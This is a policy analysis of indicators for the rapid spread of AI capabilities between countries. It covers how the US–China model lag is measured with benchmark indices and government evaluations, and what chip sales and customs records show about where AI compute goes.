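# Early-Warning Indicators for the Rapid Spread of AI Capabilities Between Countries

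## What counts as rapid spread, and what would a warning be?

If only one country's AI systems can do a task this year, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software, another country's systems may be able to do it a few months later. An early-warning indicator is an observable sign that changes before the capability spreads, early enough for someone to act on it. A jump in chip imports or a burst of unusual queries to an American company's model might be one.

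On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), they told business leaders that these models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence in computer networks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. The rest of the three pages is mostly advice to install software fixes faster, disconnect what need not be online, replace old systems and rehearse for a breach. Satter (2026), in the Reuters report *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*, called the warning light on details. The agencies did not name any country, company or model, or mention foreign developers catching up.

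The official document is a warning about cyber risk, and the explanation involving foreign models comes from the press. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain*, reported the same week that, according to officials, the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency. It added, without attributing the claim to anyone, that China and Japan had "gotten closer, faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". Computer Weekly, in *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, linked the advice to concerns that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea might rapidly catch up, though the agencies had not mentioned such concerns.

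The phrase from Axios is a good basis for a definition because it compares when a capability arrived with when it was expected. A rapid-diffusion event happens when a second country matches a capability much sooner than past lags suggest. The lag is the time between the first model to reach some level of capability and the first model from another country to reach it. China's recent lag behind the United States is about six and a half months, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that publishes on AI risk. A Chinese model that matched an American one after six months would therefore be close to the usual lag, while one that did so after six weeks would be a rapid-diffusion event. Nobody has published what the intelligence agencies expected, so outsiders cannot check whether they were surprised.

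### Models, training and compute

An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train a model, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Both training and inference take compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running one for a single user takes far fewer, but serving millions of users also takes a great many.

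AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips from the American company Nvidia that would have the same total arithmetic speed. A thousand chips half as fast as an H100 come to 500 H100e. The conversion leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which also affect what a developer can do with them.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, usually through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. Or it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and run and that the developer cannot take back. 80,000 Hours notes that most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, and considers this a major difference from American practice.

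### Access, production and use

AI "diffusion" may mean that a country has access to a capability, that it can produce the capability itself, or that its firms, offices and armed forces use it widely. A country can have any one of these without the others, and the difference matters for measuring the spread.

Access to AI capabilities can end suddenly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company responded by shutting off access for everyone, including customers abroad, as Axios reported. If those customers had downloaded the weights, no US order could have removed the files from their machines.

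The Japanese system in the Axios story is a harder case, because counting it as Japan "catching up" confuses producing a capability with having access to it. *Sakana Fugu* describes a language model that passes parts of a task to other companies' models, checks their work and combines it. Sakana AI claims that its Fugu Ultra matches Fable 5 and an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. Neither was publicly accessible, so they were not among the models Fugu draws on, and Sakana AI took their scores from Anthropic's own reports, which leaves the parity as a vendor's claim. Even if it holds, Japan has produced the coordinator but only has access to the models underneath, which Axios described as American laboratories' work. Sakana AI advertises that the system can route around any single supplier that withdraws, but if all the American suppliers withdrew together, much of the capability would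 presumably be lost.

Many economists and strategists instead take spread to mean wide use. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, distinguishes a race towards the frontier from a race to spread AI through the economy and a race to find applications for it. She thinks China and some smaller countries are better placed in the last two. *China is running multiple AI races*, from Brookings, likewise describes Chinese developers as competing on things other than frontier capability. But use is a poor guide to capability, since a country may use mediocre models widely or keep an excellent one in a single laboratory. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, warn against directly inferring what AI systems can do from how many organisations have adopted them.

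Capability diffusion means that something AI systems could first do in one country becomes possible in another, whether through import, copying or independent development. It covers access and production, but not wide use, which may come later or not at all. The lag defined above tracks only production, which is too narrow for some purposes, because a downloaded foreign model is as useful to an attacker as an equally capable domestic one.

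### How a capability crosses a border

The most visible route is through AI chips. A country can train its own models on chips that it buys or obtains through diversion, the movement of goods from a declared buyer to an undeclared one. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and 80,000 Hours argues that Chinese developers could not keep up without American chips. A developer can also rent compute in a data centre abroad, which leaves no customs record in its own country because no chips enter it. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent to Chinese entities. It also cited a Reuters report that Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had allegedly postponed releases because it lacked advanced chips.

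Capabilities also spread through finished models. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, its capabilities are available the same day in every country with an internet connection and enough chips to run it. When a developer keeps its weights private, a competitor can still try distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) describes querying the private model millions of times through its API and collecting the answers as training data. An intruder or an insider can also steal the weights themselves, or the unpublished methods behind them, which gives the recipient the original rather than the imitation that distillation would produce.

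Distillation is also the most disputed of the routes. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an advisory on what they called industrial-scale campaigns (NSA, 2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since 2024, as Defense One reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique but objected to how these companies used it, according to Intelligence Community News in *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The Chinese embassy had already dismissed a similar White House charge in April as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and Tom's Hardware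 notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation.

Researchers carry know-how that published papers leave out, and they add to a country's absorptive capacity, which is its ability to understand, adapt and use technology from outside. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing share stay there to work. Sometimes a second country invents a capability independently. For example, DeepSeek's method for getting more out of fewer chips owed a good deal to its own engineers. Independent invention is probably the hardest route to observe from outside, because nothing has to cross a border.

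The routes differ in speed. Andersson Lipcsey (2024), in *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries*, expects trade in goods to spread capabilities slowly, joint research somewhat faster, and direct exchange between firms fastest. This ranking is based on earlier literature and reasoning rather than measured speeds. The routes also leave different traces. A shipment appears in customs data, a distillation campaign in a company's account logs, and a researcher's move between laboratories in their list of publications.

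### What makes a sign a warning

A falling barometer is a leading indicator of rain because it changes before the rain starts. Drops on the window are a coincident indicator. A swollen stream the next morning is a lagging indicator, which comes too late to serve as a warning but is good evidence of how much rain fell. If the barometer drops at noon and the rain begins at three, the lead time is three hours, which is enough to bring in the washing but not enough to repair a roof. If the barometer drops and the day stays dry, the drop was a false alarm.

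A rain forecast has to name the day because a false alarm is a warning that no event follows within a stated period. If the forecaster doesn't say when it will rain, the forecast can never be counted as a false alarm. The value of a forecast also depends on the local climate. Where it rains every afternoon, a forecast of afternoon rain is worth nothing, however often it comes true. Statisticians use the term "base rate" for how often an event happens, before anyone consults an indicator.

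With AI, a purchase of chips can precede a training run, which precedes the release of a model, which precedes any survey of how many firms use it. Whether a sign is leading, coincident or lagging depends on which event the watcher cares about. The release of a strong open-weight model in China is a coincident sign of Chinese capability, but a leading sign for a third country whose developers will build on that model. It may even be a lagging sign for China. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that the Chinese had very good models they had not shown anyone, in which case the public release would come well after the capability.

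A testable warning must specify the capability, how to measure it, the country, the period and, ideally, a probability. One example would be "There is a one in four chance that a Chinese model will match today's best American model on this set of hacking tasks within three months." The Five Eyes agencies specified only a rough period. They were reasonably urging company boards to act, but nobody will be able to tell later whether their warning was right.

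### Who would use one

Export-control officials want to know which route a capability is taking so that they can inspect a shipper or rewrite a rule. Rules take months to draft and longer to have an effect, so these officials need long lead times. They can tolerate false alarms that lead to an inspection much more easily than ones that lead to a ban on legitimate trade.

Cyber defenders are in an easier position because they need to know roughly when attackers will have a given capability, however they get it, and most of what defenders would do in response is worth doing anyway. In June 2026, according to Satter, CISA cut the time that US government officials have to deal with serious vulnerabilities to three days, citing AI threats. This makes networks safer even if the threat arrives later than expected. Defenders also don't always need to know which country the capability will come from.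 Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, quoted by Scripps News in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, pointed out that while attention was on Anthropic, someone else could produce the next highly capable model.

Military planners have to consider how AI is used as well as the models themselves, and to look years ahead, because forces are slow to buy equipment and train people. Bego writes that the war in Ukraine has persuaded many of them that success depends on commercial technology as well as the arms industry. This gives them more to watch. A false alarm leads them to spend money on the wrong threat, and a rival may respond to the build-up with one of its own.

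Some governments would hope to see the same indicators point to rapid spread. Negele and colleagues put European companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5 per cent. They also fault European governments for limited "strategic awareness", the ability to monitor what frontier developers are doing. An official in Brussels may welcome a sign that a capability will arrive soon, and worry if no indicator shows one for a long time.

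Warnings also affect the debate over whether American companies should slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind. Qian argues that talk of China "catching up" mixes frontier capability with other matters and often mistakes ambitions for achievements, and fears that such talk will become a permanent argument against regulation. If Qian is right, a vague or exaggerated warning does harm even when nobody acts on it directly.

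### The case for letting capabilities spread

Many governments do not see the fast arrival of AI capabilities as a policy failure, though much of this vocabulary comes from people who fear diffusion. In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, 87 countries endorsed a declaration that calls affordable access to AI resources critical to "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". They also took note of a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The 87 included China, Russia, Japan and all the Five Eyes members, whose agencies issued their warning four months later. The two positions are compatible, because a government can want cheap translation and medical software to reach everyone and still fear the spread of automated hacking.

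There is also a security argument for diffusion. The Five Eyes agencies urged defenders to use AI to find weaknesses sooner, which requires access to it. The June export order covered foreign nationals in general, so it appears to have cut off British and Australian defenders too. Bego adds that a wider spread of producers would bring new sources of innovation and reduce dependence on a few countries and firms, though she also expects more instability, less compatible systems and greater exposure to bad actors.

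Poorer countries face risks from both slow and fast diffusion. Andersson Lipcsey argues that slow diffusion would make them less competitive and leave them further behind rich countries, while very fast diffusion could destroy jobs before governments with little money for retraining could respond. He says the labour-market effect needs much more research. A few months' notice would also be useful to a labour ministry in such a country.

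## How far apart are countries, and how is the distance measured?

To check a warning that China will soon match the best American model, analysts need a way to tell whether and when it did. Published estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from less than two months to eight months. Analysts compare different models, use different tests and disagree about what counts as catching up, and each of these differences can change the estimate by months.

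### From many tests to one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to test many models, and a model's score is usually the share it solves. No single benchmark is enough to compare models for long, because its scores barely distinguish between models that solve almost all of the problems or between models that solve almost none. Analysts therefore combine results from many benchmarks, including some that older or newer models were never tested on.

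Examiners have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of every pupil and the difficulty of every question together, from the record of who answered what correctly. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats AI models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. In its version, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

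p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. A statistical program then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results.

CAISI scores models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which scored 800, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

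The other widely used score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It uses results on whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the ability at which a model would score 50 per cent, and the slope is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model's index score is the ability that best predicts its results on whichever benchmarks it has taken.

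The ECI scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, with no margin of error, which suggests that these two models anchor the scale. The other scores shift a little as new results come in. GPT-5.2 Pro, for instance, scores 154.19 in one of Epoch's 2026 tables and 155.07 in a later one.

### From a score gap to months

A lag can be measured backward or forward in time, as scaling01 points out. The backward-looking gap is the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will take to reach today's frontier. Most published figures are backward-looking, because the forward-looking gap has to be forecast.

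The two measures can differ a great deal. For Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, scaling01 estimates a backward gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Extending the trend in Chinese scores, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview only in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview launched. A cyber defender asking how long there is to prepare for Mythos-level attacks from elsewhere needs the second number. That number is less certain, because Anthropic never published an ECI score for Mythos Preview and the calculation starts from a converted one.

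Even backward-looking gaps depend on what counts as a match. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which had an ECI score of 159.35. The best open-weight model at the time, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.60. This gap of just under 8 points was close to the average of 8 that Epoch AI found between the best closed and open models from January to late May. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace it takes 6.9 months to gain 8 points, and at 15 points a year it takes 6.4 months. Yet Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months for January to late May.

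The gap on that April day is shorter when measured between release dates than when estimated by dividing the score difference by a trend. The frontier first passed 151.60 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. Because the frontier moves in jumps, the gap between release dates can be longer or shorter than the trend estimate on any given day.

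The larger difference comes from a margin of tolerance. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark results at random and refits the index to estimate the uncertainty in each score. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these resamples, so a model that is probably worse can still count as level. If the 2.6-point gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro falls within this tolerance, the lag would be measured only from 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released still better models, and would shrink to two and a half months.

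Over the whole period, the tolerance shortens the measured lag by about two months. Epoch AI says its four-month average would rise to six if an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one, which is close to what the division gives. The four-month figure is the cautious one for a defender, who wants to know when an equally capable open model might plausibly exist, but six months is a better estimate of when one probably did.

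### Why the published figures disagree

The estimate with the longest record comes from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and measures how long ago the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then drops. It has ranged from four months to 14. The longest lag ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model matched it in May 2024. The newest models in this comparison date from December 2025, so the average leaves out the Chinese releases of 2026.

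The eight-month lag in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro mainly describes that one model, which performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The two models' ECI scores are also close, at 149.24 for V4 Pro and 150 for GPT-5 in Epoch AI's September table. But Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released four days before V4 Pro, scored 151.00 on that index, so the lag for China as a whole would have been shorter that week.

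DeepSeek's own results were more favorable. CAISI notes that, in this data, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both released about two months earlier. DeepSeek estimated its lag at three to six months, longer than its benchmark table alone would suggest.

Stanford University's estimate of the gap looks the smallest. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford's AI Index had Claude Opus 4.6 leading the best Chinese model by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. The scores come from a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, and Caixin gives them only in a summary it labels AI-generated. Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, so it led by about 40. On the scale such leaderboards normally use, a 40-point lead means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

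Expressing the lead as a percentage of this kind of score is close to meaningless, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 points from every score would leave the votes unchanged but raise the lead to more than 8 per cent. Converting the lead to months is more informative. In the same summary, OpenAI's o1 scored about 1,406 in February 2025. If o1 was roughly the leader then, the top score has since risen by about 7.5 points a month, and 40 points represent a little over five months. This rough calculation uses only two dates, but it suggests that "near-parity" and a lag of several months can describe the same data.

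The four-month gap is strictly between open and closed models, not between countries, though most of the same models are involved. Epoch AI says that the open-closed gap and the Chinese-American one closely resemble each other, but its published averages differ. In an earlier study, open models lagged by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, while Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months over nearly the same years. The more generous tolerance probably explains much of the difference. American open-weight models explain some of it too, since Meta's Llama 3.1-405B reached GPT-4's level two months before any Chinese model exceeded it on the September scores.

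The choice of index matters as much as the choice of tolerance. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a commercial ranking, scaling01 puts Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Multi-step tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of that ranking. If present trends hold, Chinese models will overtake American ones on it in late 2027, whereas scaling01's trend lines for the ECI never cross. The author reasonably prefers the ECI as a measure of general ability because it accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark, but treats the commercial ranking as a fair guide to everyday usefulness.

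Most of these estimates probably understate the gap. Epoch AI gives two reasons to think its own estimate of the gap between open and closed models is too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Leading American companies also don't always release their best models, so their public models may lag behind their internal ones. For example, according to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. Chinese companies may also hold models back, which would have the opposite effect on the estimates.

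These averages are little guide to other countries. The best French model in Epoch AI's September table is Mistral Medium 3.5, which came out in April 2026 and scored 142.51. OpenAI's o1 had passed that level 16 months earlier. That gap is well above the 6 to 12 months that Negele and colleagues gave for European companies in 2025, but one company's models are weak evidence for a national average.

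### Objections to the government's tests

A handful of tests account for most of V4 Pro's shortfall in CAISI's evaluation. On the three mathematics benchmarks it scored 96 or 97 per cent, level with GPT-5.5 or no more than 3 points behind. The large gaps were on three benchmarks that DeepSeek's report did not feature:

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
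| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Solve abstract reasoning puzzles | 46% | 79% |

Two of the three use private tasks, so DeepSeek can't check whether the tasks are fair or marked correctly. The hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the puzzles and inferred the other results statistically.

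The measured lag also depends on who chooses the benchmarks, since a tester who favours tasks on which Chinese models are weak will find a longer one. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has a stake in the answer. CAISI's announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI's findings could still be right, but outsiders have good reason to want to see the tasks it used.

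CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, which is a good answer to the charge of picking benchmarks after seeing the scores. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark, to rule out errors in how it ran the model. The case for private tests is that a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. Committing in advance doesn't settle whether the set gives the right weight to each skill. CAISI gives equal weight to five areas (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and a buyer of office software would weight them differently.

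The best evidence for the eight-month gap comes from outside the government. The ECI, which relies on models having enough public benchmark results, also places V4 Pro just below GPT-5. If private tests or unfair selection had produced the whole gap, the ECI and the government's estimate should disagree. They agree, so DeepSeek's two-month comparison looks more like the outlier.

How a tester runs a model can also affect its scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which tested a later Chinese model, used the wording that the developer recommended for mathematics questions. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. On an index where a few points correspond to several months, missing such a detail could noticeably increase the measured lag.

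### Different skills, different lags

A single score hides large differences in how well a model does at different tasks. Kimi K3 was level with Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, according to scaling01. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot AI's own 35 benchmarks included no hacking, biology or chemistry tests, although those are the skills security officials worry about most.

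For some time the widest gaps were in software and hacking. In September 2025 CAISI reported that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks in these areas than the best DeepSeek model. Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 93.1 per cent on one mathematics benchmark, against 91.8 for GPT-5, but 40.0 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, against 73.5 for GPT-5. Distillation could be one reason for this unevenness, if some skills are easier to copy than others.

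By mid-2026 the order had changed, at least when measured in months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. It therefore lagged by six months overall but only about four in hacking.

GLM-5.2 was still much worse at hacking than the American models, despite the shorter lag. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, it scored 21 per cent against 57 for Mythos Preview. When the best models improve quickly, a very large gap can open in four months. A warning system needs to track both the lag in months and the score gap, because the lag alone would miss this difference in ability and the score gap alone would overstate how long defenders have.

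The most detailed test of a single skill is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by America's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 in the same tests. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

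The evaluators also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI do not convert this difference into a lag in months. Their overall hacking estimate for Kimi K3 has a wide margin of error because it relies on ExploitBench alone.

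Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable American models finished it six and seven times. It clearly hasn't matched them on average performance, but whether it has matched their capability depends on how reliable a capability has to be. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, and a model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real networks would be harder to attack. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, as UK AISI and CAISI point out, so on a real network an early failure might end the campaign.

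### Counting rapid-diffusion events

The definition of a rapid-diffusion event does not specify how much sooner than usual a match must come. As an illustration, suppose the lag must be less than half the average of all earlier lags. The table below, based on Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, lists each American model since GPT-4 that set a new record on the ECI, the first Chinese model with an equal or higher score, and the number of days between the two releases. The last column gives the threshold, which is half the average of the lags already complete before that Chinese model came out.

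| American record | Released | First Chinese match | Released | Lag (days) | Event if under (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 Sep 2024 | 555 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 Sep 2024 | 203 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 Sep 2024 | 163 | – |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 Sep 2024 | 129 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | 189 | 131 |
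| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 130 | 124 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | 220 | 114 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | 116 | 114 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 286 | 107 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 231 | 107 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | 243 | 111 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | 182 | 111 |
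| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 182 | 110 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 217 | 109 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 161 | 109 |

The 15 lags average 214 days, or seven months, which happens to equal the published average despite the different method. GPT-4's lag is 18 months here instead of 14 because a later model must at least equal its score to count as a match, and because the index has changed since the earlier calculation. The first four lags have no earlier baseline for comparison, and none of the other 11 counts as an event. Even Kimi K3, which revived the debate about China catching up, took about three quarters of the usual time to match GPT-5.3 Codex.

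However, DeepSeek-R1 missed the cut-off by only six days and Qwen3-235B-Thinking by only two. Both would count as events if the cut-off were 60 per cent of the average instead of half. The Qwen model could also have missed by more. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.14 points, but the margin of error on its own score spans about 5 points. Had it scored 0.2 points lower, the match would have come two months later, from a DeepSeek model.

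Counting scores within one point as equal, as Epoch AI did for its seven-month average, changes the result more. Qwen2.5-72B would then account for four events on one day in September 2024, because the only earlier lag for comparison would be the 15 months for GPT-4. A workable rule would require a minimum number of past lags and count each Chinese release once. It would also have to fix the index, the tolerance and the cut-off before anyone saw the results of a back-test.

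The same rule could apply to a single skill such as hacking, which would suit defenders better than a general index, but there are far fewer dated results. Anthropic released Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in the September data, on 9 June 2026. For a Chinese model matching it to count as an event under the rule, that model would have had to reach 162.48 points on the general index by about 24 September. The best Chinese score when the data end, in mid-August, was Kimi K3's 157.33.

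## What do sales and customs records show about where AI chips go?

Developers need chips before they can train a model, so a sudden rise in a country's chip supply could be a leading indicator. But no government publishes a count of AI chips by country. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue without a full breakdown by chip, and customs offices log the value of computers and computer parts without separating AI servers from the rest. Analysts therefore have to estimate how many chips each company sold, then who bought them, then which country they went to.

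### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from "compute", which covers AI chips and servers but excludes most networking equipment. It deducts 1 to 5 per cent for software and cloud services and splits the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives told investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price to estimate how many were sold.

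Nvidia's revenue gives a rough count of H20s, the weakened chips it designed to comply with American export rules on China. Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from compute between February 2024 and January 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 13 per cent of that, or $13.3 billion, came from the H20. At $12,200 each, that is about 1.1 million chips. Epoch AI's price range for 2024 is $10,000 to $15,000, so the number could be from about 890,000 to 1.3 million. Reuters reported that analysts estimated 1 million for 2024, which is within that range, though the analysts and Epoch AI may be relying on some of the same price reports.

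Nvidia's own statements are a better check on Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million for Hopper, about 8 per cent too high, and 2.54 million for Blackwell, about 15 per cent too low.

Errors of this size hardly matter when one country has several times as many chips as another. But other companies disclose less than Nvidia. For Google's chips, Epoch AI relies on comments by Broadcom, which supplies them, and estimates the price from the cost of the parts. For Huawei's chips, it combines outside analysts' estimates. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China, at least in rated speed, so the count is least reliable for China, the country most users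 of an early warning would be watching.

### From buyers to countries

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns AI chips to owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and Epoch's own study of large data centres. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any they rent abroad.

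The company that owns AI chips may not be the one using them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent almost all of theirs. The owner can also be hard to identify, because Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries, so its direct customer is often not the company that installs them (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*).

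Epoch AI also uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out which countries chips end up in. In October 2026, it reported that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself (summarised in *Geopolitics of AI*).

The Chinese figure is much less certain than the American one. By these shares, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, whereas 80,000 Hours put the ratio at 16, and counting by owner gives at least 14. The ratios differ partly because a chip's owner and its location can be in different countries and the figures cover different periods, but also because nobody knows the Chinese total well. Smuggled chips are probably the largest unknown. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, a range wide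 enough to change China's share by several percentage points.

### What a customs code covers

Customs offices classify goods using the Harmonized System. Countries share its codes up to the sixth digit, but no six-digit code is reserved for AI chips. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) therefore adds up trade under three codes that include AI servers, graphics processors and their parts. Those codes also cover many ordinary computers and components, and some AI equipment falls outside them, so the total may be too high or too low.

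World imports under the three codes rose from $24 billion in January 2022, ten months before the launch of ChatGPT, to $50 billion in July 2025. AI probably explains most of the increase, but little of the original $24 billion. The increase is unmistakable for the world as a whole, but not for China and Hong Kong, whose imports went from $7.2 billion to $9.4 billion over the same period. Their imports also jumped from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, then fell to $12.1 billion in April. A billion dollars of AI servers, or nearly 30,000 chips at $35,000 each, would not be noticeable among swings of that size.

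Two countries may also put the same goods under different codes. The table below adds up the Federal Reserve's monthly figures for trade from Taiwan to the United States between January and July 2025, in billions of dollars.

| Code | Main contents | US record of imports | Taiwan's record of exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units, including servers | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | 8.8 | 32.7 |
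| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | 23.0 | 9.6 |
| All three | | 59.4 | 61.5 |

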